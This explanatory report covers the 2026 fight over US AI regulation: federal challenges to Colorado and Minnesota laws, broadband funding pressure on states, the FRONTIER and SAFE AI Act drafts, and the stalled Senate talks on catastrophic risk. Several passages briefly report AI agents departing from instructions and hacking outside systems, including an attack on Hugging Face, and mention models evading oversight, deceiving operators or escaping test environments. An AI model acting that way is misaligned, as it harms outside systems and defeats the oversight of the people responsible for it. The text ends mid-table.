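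The department's own complaint was about equal protection. Colorado's rules against discrimination exempted AI systems designed to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department argued that the state thereby compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Harmeet Dhillon, the department's civil rights head, said states could not make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

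This argument would be of little use against frontier safety laws such as SB 53, which has no exemption for diversity programs. Even a complete victory in Colorado would have left the questions about disclosure and interstate commerce largely open.

On the day the department intervened, all three parties asked the court to pause the case. According to StateScoop (2026), Weiser said he would not write rules for the law until the legislative session ended, because legislators might replace the law, and would not enforce it until the rules were finished. The magistrate judge approved the pause three days later.

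Jung counts the result as the task force's first win. Colorado did stop enforcing the law and then repealed it, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort to replace it partly to pressure from the administration. But EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that Governor Jared Polis had his own doubts about regulating AI and had publicly supported the 2025 moratorium. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements. It also thought the change might leave the court with nothing to decide, since many of the provisions xAI had challenged were gone.

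### The Minnesota suit

On July 27, xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. xAI argued that the ban, which carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation, restricted too much lawful speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of the company.

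The federal court refused to block the law on July 31, the day before it took effect, and again on September 4. The judge took xAI's wait of nearly three months after the governor signed the law as a sign that any harm was not urgent. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), a tracker of lawsuits against state AI laws. xAI appealed the same day.

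xAI therefore lost this ruling, but its legal theory has not yet been rejected. The department's choice of case also fits poorly with the order's promise to protect children, since such software can be used on pictures of them.

In both states the department supported a private company. Jung expects it to have more trouble suing alone, partly because the free speech rights at stake belong to the companies, so the government would need its own legal basis. The department does not appear to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In November 2026 it formed another task force, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

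### The broadband money

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, announced on March 6 that it would miss its deadline. Its head, Arielle Roth, wanted more time to review comments and hear from state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that on June 30 she promised a House subcommittee that the guidance would come "this summer".

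On September 3 the agency directed some of the money to homes and businesses that still had no service and had been left out of the previous year's bidding. The next day it said further guidance would not come right away (Broadband Breakfast, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). Later that month six senators, led by Democrat Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Republican Susan Collins of Maine, pressed the Commerce Department to explain how states could use the rest (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

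The delay held up money for states with and without AI laws, so the threat was poorly targeted.

A dispute over net neutrality suggests how California might respond if the condition ever took effect. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November the state accepted $1.4 billion in federal broadband money while declaring that it would stand by its net neutrality laws, which the program's terms forbid. If California did the same with SB 53, the administration would have to withhold the money or sue, and a court could then decide whether the condition was legal.

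### Pressure on state legislators

The threat had some effect even without a list. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that Virginia lawmakers held back on AI bills that session partly because they feared losing broadband money. The uncertainty may have helped the administration, because legislators could not know which bills would put their state's share at risk.

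The White House also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah. It needs no legal authority to do this, and the pressure can work where a lawsuit would fail, because a Republican legislator may care more about the president's support than about a judge's view of the commerce clause. This approach is much less effective in California and New York, where Democrats control the legislature and most of the frontier rules originate.

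States kept legislating after the order. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that they were increasingly regulating chatbots used by children, employers' use of AI and developers' precautions against catastrophe. Many bills were narrower than earlier attempts, which Levy attributes mainly to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader ones. By October, Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). On December 1, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) reported that state AI regulation had expanded over the year.

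The "50 discordant" standards in Trump's order are an exaggeration. MultiState counts hundreds of state AI laws, but most place no duties on the companies that develop or use AI. Some set up study committees, for example, and others give schools guidance.

### The effect on Congress

The order probably increased the pressure on Congress, mainly because it achieved so little on its own. Companies still had to obey state laws, and also had to guess which ones the federal government would challenge. By June, Jung thought the administration had shifted its attention from agencies and lawsuits to Congress, where he believed it belonged. The White House proposal of March 2026, which the order had called for, gave Republicans in Congress something to work from.

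The order may have eased the pressure for preemption in one respect. Colorado's law was the administration's favorite example of a harmful state rule, and its repeal weakened supporters' case for acting quickly.

On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). The group included Keith Ellison, the defendant in xAI's Minnesota suit. The executive order was probably not their main reason, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Their request for federal rules also doesn't imply support for preemption, which 40 attorneys general had opposed in 2025 when it was proposed as a moratorium.

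## The 2026 drafts of a national AI law

Opponents of the 2025 moratorium complained that it would block state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In 2026 the White House, Blackburn and several House members published plans for a national AI law, most of which contained federal rules. The plans published before the November election would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but the newest drafts would let states keep stricter laws.

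Most of the drafting took place in the House, but any bill would need 60 votes in the Senate. Stan reported that Senate negotiators had their own unpublished draft, which would also override state AI laws.

| Text (2026) | State laws displaced | State laws kept | Federal duties in their place | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft, March 18 | Laws on frontier developers' catastrophic risks; most laws on AI imitations of people; no end date | General laws and common law | Duty of care; protocols for catastrophic risk | Draft |
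| White House framework, March 20 | Laws on AI development and others that impose "undue burdens"; no end date | General laws, child protection, zoning, the state's own use of AI | None specific to frontier models | Recommendations |
| Great American AI Act, June 4 | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | Laws on use and deployment | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Frontier rules moved into the FRONTIER Act |
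| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports; no end date | General laws, child protection, rules for users, state purchasing | The same duties in three tiers, plus emergency orders | No recorded vote in the House |
| FRONTIER Act revisions, November 19 | No stricter state laws | Stricter state laws | Federal evaluations and a power to block models | Published |
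| SAFE AI Act outline, November 19 | No stricter state laws | Stricter state laws | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers | Discussion draft |

### The White House framework

On March 20, the White House published the legislative proposal that Trump's executive order had called for, a few pages of recommendations with no bill text. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It also argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.

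States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They could still decide where companies may build data centers and how their own police and schools use AI.

The White House proposal would preempt California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because they regulate developers. It offered very little to replace them. It advised Congress to rely on existing agencies rather than create a new AI regulator, but none of those agencies required safety frameworks or incident reports from frontier developers. For frontier AI, the proposal therefore resembled the 2025 moratorium without the time limit.

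The interstate argument supports Congress's power to act, but it doesn't explain why states should stop before Congress has written rules of its own.

### Blackburn's terms

Blackburn had released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, two days earlier. She had led the vote to remove the moratorium, but she had always insisted only that federal protections for children and privacy come before preemption. Her bill was an attempt to pass both together.

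Blackburn's draft combined several bills she had promoted for years. The Kids Online Safety Act would make platforms take reasonable care to protect minors from harmful design features. The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right to control AI copies of their voice and likeness. She also wanted to repeal Section 230, impose a duty of care on AI developers and let people sue over defective AI products, an idea Hawley also supported. The largest frontier developers would have to adopt protocols for catastrophic risks and report on them to the Department of Homeland Security.

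In exchange, the draft would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and most state laws on AI imitations, but not general laws or the common law. The 2025 text of the NO FAKES Act also exempted laws on AI imitations that were in force at the start of that year, which would protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

Blackburn gave up little with this preemption. Tennessee had no frontier AI law, and her failed compromise with Cruz had not protected such laws either. The preempted state powers mattered mainly to California and New York, and she would get national versions of the protections her supporters wanted.

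Blackburn named her draft after the president, but it conflicted with his proposal. The White House wanted light regulation, while her draft would expose technology companies to many more lawsuits by imposing a duty of care and repealing Section 230. She does not appear to have introduced it as a bill.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a preemption bill with him before he persuaded Trahan, who had written to OpenAI with Warren in 2024. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill. On June 4, they and two more Republicans and two more Democrats released a 269-page discussion draft.

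The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office that named some of the laws affected. California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of its law on watermarking AI content. According to the document, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the bill did not distinguish this from preemption.

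Trahan's office used "federalized" to mean that Congress would adopt similar rules and let state attorneys general enforce them. The 2025 moratorium had offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. But a state that can only enforce a federal rule can't tighten it when models become more dangerous.

#### The federal duties

The draft defined frontier models by the familiar threshold of 10^26 training operations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year would have to publish a safety framework covering much the same catastrophic risks as SB 53. They would also have to explain how they protect model weights, respond to serious incidents and manage the risks of models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

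The draft's main addition to California's approach was outside auditing. Independent verification organizations would check the largest developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) took those developers to include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also required incident reports and protected whistleblowers.

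Obernolte and Trahan also revived the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cruz had helped to stop in 2024. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the two lawmakers took text from the earlier bill to write CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The center would evaluate AI systems from the United States and its competitors.

Most companies that merely use AI would have seen little change, as the law firm McGuireWoods pointed out in *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

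#### The response

Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats attacked the draft within two days. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the problem, as quoted by McGuireWoods. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported that industry groups opposed it too.

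Some of the sharpest criticism came from groups that wanted frontier regulation. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft turned existing state protections into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought the federal duties were too weak to justify blocking state laws. LawAI considered the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought preemption made it harmful on balance.

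Obernolte and Trahan had made their case in a Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They called the state laws "serious work" but argued that the risks of AI don't stop at state lines. They also thought that only a law written by both parties would survive changes of government. They could tell critics of particular provisions that the text was a discussion draft, which they had published to collect comments before introducing a bill.

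They have a good point about durability, since a law with Republican sponsors is harder for a later Republican Congress to repeal. California's legislature also can't bind a developer in Texas that does no business in California. The draft's weakness was that its federal duties covered only frontier models, while its preemption clause covered the development of any AI model. It might have preempted a state rule on how developers test hiring software for bias, for example, without putting a federal rule in its place.

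The three-year limit reduced the damage, but three years is a long time in AI development. GPT-4 had been released only a little over three years before the draft came out.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the frontier part of their draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the seven weeks from discussion draft to bill as fast for Congress. The bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections and its section on CAISI. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the new system instead.

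The bill has three tiers, and each adds duties to the one below it.

Developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. They would also have to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A large developer is one that, over the past three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would also have to register with the government, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. Every three months, it would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models.

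The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers in this tier would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to report at least every six months on whether their safety measures are adequate. This would add to the annual audit, which only establishes whether a company keeps its own promises.

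#### How strong are the assessments?

The verification organizations would apply an unusual standard, accepting a developer's precautions if the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases and double economic growth could use those expectations to justify a considerable chance of disaster. Nobody can reliably measure either the benefits or the risk.

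If the organization finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the organization then gives its opinion of that response. The bill sets fines for failing to hire an assessor, give it access or respond to its report, but not for declining to follow its advice. However, the Under Secretary could write regulations that make corrections mandatory in some circumstances.

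The assessments might also start late. The duty begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organization with room for a client, so it never begins if no suitable organization applies. ARI has warned that no private market for this work exists yet and wants the government to do the assessments until one develops. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), ARI said the new bill was better than the June draft but not yet good enough.

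The bill's sponsors tried to encourage such a market by protecting licensed organizations from lawsuits. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the organization that had assessed it only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct with "clear and convincing evidence". Some protection makes sense, because small firms could hardly insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster, but with this much protection a careless assessor would face few consequences beyond losing its licence.

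#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop or limit the release, internal use or development of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days. After offering the developer a hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it. The penalty for violating an order could be $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

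These powers go well beyond those in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. As under the Romney bill, developers could release a model unless the government stepped in.

The bill loosely defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A Secretary could use this wording against a company the administration dislikes. A court could review a final order, but could suspend a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies some protection from improvised presidential orders.

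#### What would happen to SB 53?

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's, but permanent. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and reporting of safety incidents. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers.

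California's laws on training data and watermarking, which the June draft would have displaced in whole or part, would probably survive because they have little to do with catastrophic risk. SB 53 would lose its two main duties, on safety frameworks and incident reports. Its whistleblower protections would probably remain because the clause doesn't mention employment.

The federal replacements are in some ways stricter. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and an auditor would check whether the developer complies with its own framework. Considering only existing laws, Californians would lose little and might gain. They would be worse off later if the state wanted to respond to a new danger in one of the three areas and had to wait for Congress or the Commerce Department.

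The word "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 isn't new because it was in force before the federal law. The sponsors more likely meant any duty beyond the federal ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* describes their aim as avoiding a patchwork of state rules, which fits this second reading. Under it, a state could keep duties identical to the federal ones.

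The bill also leaves gaps between the state rules it removes and the federal rules it adds:

- The preemption clause has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. SB 53's duties could lapse months before the replacements began.
- States could not require incident reports from the developer of any AI model, while the federal duty would cover only models above 10^26 operations.
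- A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would have to publish a framework under SB 53 but not under the federal bill.

A committee could close the first gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties apply. Closing the other two would require a clause that displaces state rules only for developers who must follow the corresponding federal rule.

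The clause might not stop a state from passing a more drastic law. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would arguably fall outside all three areas if it didn't require disclosures, audits or reports. Developers would probably argue that such a ban conflicted with the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers, and a court would have to decide.

#### Status in the House

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and other panels the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by then (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte and Trahan had won over few of the Democrats who objected to preemption.

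### From ceiling to floor

On November 19, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that would no longer override stricter state laws. The same day, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released the outline of a second bill that would set minimum federal standards and let states go further. Their SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers. It would also create civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

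Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office. Maloy said it would give companies clear rules and an outside check, while leaving Utah and other states free to "set safeguards of their own". Her support is significant because the White House had pressed Utah Republicans to drop their own AI legislation. Beyer said the three were still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice on the text.

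They had a full discussion draft within two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Trahan's revised bill and with the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced around the same time. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill is the most demanding because developers would need approval before each release. Trahan's is the least prescriptive. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

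Under any of these bills, SB 53 would stay in force alongside the federal rules. A developer might have to report the same incident to the federal, California and New York governments, unless California accepted the federal report as a substitute. The gaps in the July text would matter much less, because a state duty would no longer disappear before its federal counterpart took effect.

The election probably explains much of the change. In June, Trahan needed Republican support to pass anything, and Obernolte wanted preemption in return. By November 19, Democrats had won control of both chambers for the next Congress, and many of them opposed preemption. The attack on Hugging Face had also made it harder to argue that states should leave regulation to the federal government.

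The revision also removed the main reason for companies to support the bill. It leaves them with new federal duties on top of differing state laws, and the Cato Institute had objected to the same thing in Cantwell's plan. The objection is sound for a developer that must prepare similar documents for several governments, but it is a weaker argument against federal rules in general, because the largest developers already publish frameworks and could reuse most of the work.

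It is unclear whether Obernolte supports Trahan's revisions, which give up the uniform national standard he had sought. If he does not, the bill would lose its lead Republican sponsor, and Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate next year. Any of these bills still pending on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

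## The 2026 Senate talks on catastrophic AI risk

In 2026, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, negotiated a national AI law in private while House members published drafts of their own. In mid-September their bill still looked like the Senate's best chance to act on AI that year. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and the three do not appear to have published a text since.

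Over the summer, AI agents departed from their instructions and hacked outside systems, and researchers who had left leading AI companies publicly warned of the technology's dangers. By early September, members of both parties were calling for more oversight, according to the Reuters report *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026).

### What the negotiators were drafting

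Thune and Klobuchar started from the bill they had taken through the Commerce Committee in 2024, aides said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That bill sorted AI systems by use, while the new draft would apply to the models with the most advanced capabilities. In that respect, the draft was closer to the Romney group's plan than to the 2024 bill.

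Most of what is publicly known about the draft comes from the two Senate aides, the lobbyist and the other person close to the talks who spoke to Rozen. Every part of the draft was still under negotiation when her report appeared on September 11.

The draft would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

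Congress doesn't need to update a duty of care whenever models acquire a new ability, but it is hard to decide what care is reasonable. In a malpractice case, a court can look to decades of medical practice, but frontier developers have only a few years of practice and largely invented it themselves. If they all tested their models poorly, each could say that it had done what the others did. A court may still find a whole industry careless, but it needs some outside standard to do so.

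The government would also gain the power to block the release of models it considered unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how far this power would go.

Much would depend on whether the developer could release the model during the lawsuit. Suppose the Commerce Department blocked a model because its testers thought it could help design a pathogen. If the developer had to wait for the court, a year-long case could use up most of the model's commercial life, and the government would in effect win even with weak evidence. If the developer could release the model in the meantime, the ruling might come too late, especially if people had already downloaded the weights. The judge might also have to weigh classified evidence about weapons.

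Court review would still be a useful check on political favoritism. In August, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and four Democratic colleagues had asked the administration to explain its "unpredictable oversight" of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The government was already reviewing some frontier models before release under a voluntary program the White House had set up by executive order. The senators complained that the program's standards for judging a model's national security risk were opaque. If Congress made such reviews binding without allowing an appeal, companies would have little protection against arbitrary decisions.

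The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on "certain risks" from AI models. One aide gave the example of someone using a model to design nuclear or biological weapons.

A preemption clause limited to weapons would block only part of California's SB 53. California could no longer make developers explain how they keep their models from helping with weapons, but it could still make them explain how they prevent cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers would still have to publish most of the same safety framework, so the clause would save them very little work. Companies that wanted relief from state rules would therefore need a clause covering every catastrophic risk, and Democrats could then reasonably ask for equally broad federal duties.

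### Who would run the tests?

According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would control the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted the law to require developers to work with government experts to "verify and test models". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing. Cantwell had given the negotiators feedback earlier but was outside the talks by mid-September. Hawley also favored a government program, run by the Energy Department.

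Cruz said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The phrase could mean private auditors, an expert panel or actual judges. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the 2025 moratorium, suggested a kind of Manhattan Project in which companies would work out how to regulate themselves, and Congress could later write some of the results into law.

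The choice of tester would largely determine how strict the duty of care was. If developers ran the tests, the Commerce Secretary would judge a company by its own evidence. Private testers would give a second opinion, but a developer that hires its own tester can look for a lenient one. Government scientists have no stake in the model's sale and can use classified knowledge about weapons. But they are hard to recruit at government salaries, and a developer would have to trust the government to keep its model secure.

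The senators also disagreed about which dangers the tests should cover. Cruz wrote on X that the bill would "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Cantwell's list also included sophisticated cyberattacks. A law limited to Cruz's two examples would not have covered the agents' hacking that summer, which was a major reason for acting. The draft's broader phrase, "catastrophic risks", might have covered it, depending on the definition.

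Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described members within each party as "all over the map."

### Three weeks in September

Cruz had scheduled a committee markup for the weeks before the August recess but cancelled it. Stan reports that Cruz wanted to focus on child safety legislation instead. In September, Cruz said the committee might hold one after all.

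On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The next morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) predicted "a rocky road ahead" because senators disagreed about how far to go. Cantwell had posted her concerns on X on September 9, so they probably disagreed throughout.

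Republican leaders were already lowering expectations on September 15. Thune told reporters the bill took the "right approach" but he was unsure whether it would get any traction. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not see a solution that would get a vote, and pointed to the short schedule and other priorities. Cruz said the question was whether the two parties could agree. After the Republican policy lunch that day, several senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

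A day later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had both confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Any markup would have to wait until the lame duck, the session between an election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said.

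### Substance, schedule and the White House

The schedule was tight. Rozen noted that the House planned to meet for only one week before the November 3 election, and the Senate for about three. Even a bill with 60 votes can take a week of Senate floor time if its opponents use every delay the rules allow.

Congress had too little time to pass a law that autumn, but the negotiators could have introduced a bill in minutes, and the committee could have marked it up in a morning. By September 29 it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce one before the election. The shortage of time doesn't explain why the three senators had no agreed text, and Cruz himself blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement.

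President Trump made an agreement less attractive to Republicans. He called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would cost America its lead over China, though nothing reported about the Senate draft involved such a moratorium. A Republican senator who supported the bill would have defied the president a few weeks before an election, and the House, where Johnson controlled the floor, would probably have ignored the bill.

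Still, some Republicans disagreed with Trump in public. Tillis rejected the word "hoax", and Thune and Cruz kept negotiating after the president's posts.

The White House was also open to some federal AI legislation. Its March 2026 proposal had asked Congress to override state laws and offered no specific duties for frontier developers. Trump might well have signed a bill like that, but Klobuchar and other Democrats would have had little reason to vote for it. Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Republicans could not reach 60 votes alone, so the two sides had to agree on how much federal regulation would justify overriding state laws.

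The dispute over testing was part of that question, and it seems the most likely immediate cause of the standstill. White House opposition probably discouraged Republicans from offering more. The short schedule mainly left the negotiators less time to close the gap.

### Warner's bill on the Senate floor

On September 29, the day of the reported standstill, Warner tried to bypass the talks. He and fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey asked the Senate to pass Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, but Cruz objected.

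The bill would create a safety board and require access to new models 45 days before release. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases.

A company that planned to release a model on November 15 would thus have to provide access by October 1. Those 45 days are half the 90 that the Romney group's bill allowed for a review. They should be enough to run existing tests, but perhaps not to design a new one if the model shows an unexpected ability. The 30-day deadline is twice California's 15 days, so a state office could still hear about many incidents first. The 72-hour deadline matches those in New York's RAISE Act and the House's FRONTIER Act.

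Cruz still hoped for his own bill with Klobuchar. Around this time he said a federal standard would need to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws" and give independent judges a role. If he had let Warner's bill through, he would have lost the chance to bargain over either point in it.

Cruz's objection was defensible, whatever his aims. The bill would have affected the release schedule of every leading AI company, and unanimous consent would have let it pass the Senate without a debate or a recorded vote. The Romney and Hawley bills contained drafting mistakes that a committee could have caught, and Warner's bill may have had some too.

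The three Democrats are unlikely to have expected the request to succeed. Senators mostly make such requests to force an opponent to object in public, as Hawley had done to Cruz in December 2023. Cruz complained then that the Commerce Committee had not examined Hawley's bill. A similar complaint would have been weaker in 2026, because Cruz chaired the committee and had cancelled its markup before the recess.

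### The White House Accord

The same day, Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump offered as an alternative to legislation. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only machines smarter than people. Trump promised the government would not limit AI development, and presented the accord as a way for the companies to police themselves.

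The accord had no firm deadlines until December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House announced on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

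The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards are due. This matters little if they spend January getting to know the companies, but a contract signed in December may not fit standards published a month later. The bigger weakness is that each company chooses its own auditor. A company can also leave a voluntary accord, although one that publicly promises an audit and then skips it might face a charge of deceiving its customers.

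Six large companies agreed to the accord on outside audits within about two months, while the senators working on the Senate draft could not agree on who should test a model. The accord also gave Republicans who disliked regulation a reason to wait to see whether self-policing worked. If it does, Congress could later make the same audits compulsory at little extra cost to these six companies. The accord would not cover developers that had never signed it.

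### Cantwell's framework

On October 7 Cantwell published her own six-point framework, without bill text. It would have NIST write safety standards for frontier models, including openly released ones, and update them as the risks changed. The standards would cover loss of control and agents that escape from secure testing environments. Systems would face closer review if they had dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that may bypass safety controls.

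Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check whether developers met the standards. Developers would have to disclose risks and their precautions to the public. They would also have to report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

Continuous testing would be more demanding than a single review before release, but there is a good reason for it. Developers keep changing their models after release and connecting them to new tools, so a model that was safe in March may be able to do more harm in June. Because the testing would never end, the government would need far more testers than under Warner's 45-day rule.

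The framework went well beyond Cantwell's earlier position. In February she and Todd Young had reintroduced their bill to have the Commerce Department's AI center develop voluntary standards. Cruz had warned in 2024 that the government's best practices were only "supposedly" optional. He could now say he had been right about where Cantwell's approach was heading, though she proposed to make the standards binding openly, through an act of Congress.

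She had moved a little closer to Cruz on testing. In September she had mentioned only the national laboratories, but a Democratic committee aide now told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside firms might be better at detecting whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cruz's "independent judges" could have been among those firms. The two senators still disagreed sharply on whether the government should write the standards, and probably on preemption.

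The aide said that enforcement was still undecided and might include civil or criminal penalties, which punish a company after it has broken a rule. A bill based on the framework would still have to specify whether the government could keep a model that failed its tests off the market, as the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft proposed.

In the Cato Institute's reply two days later, Londono accepted that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it overrode state laws. Three weeks earlier, a coalition led by ARI had written to Senate leaders asking for a federal floor, which would let states pass stricter laws. Cantwell's position was between the two. She objected to preemption by a weak standard but had not ruled it out for a strong one. That left room for a deal in October, when neither party knew who would control the Senate in January.

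| Plan | Binding on companies? | Who would check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
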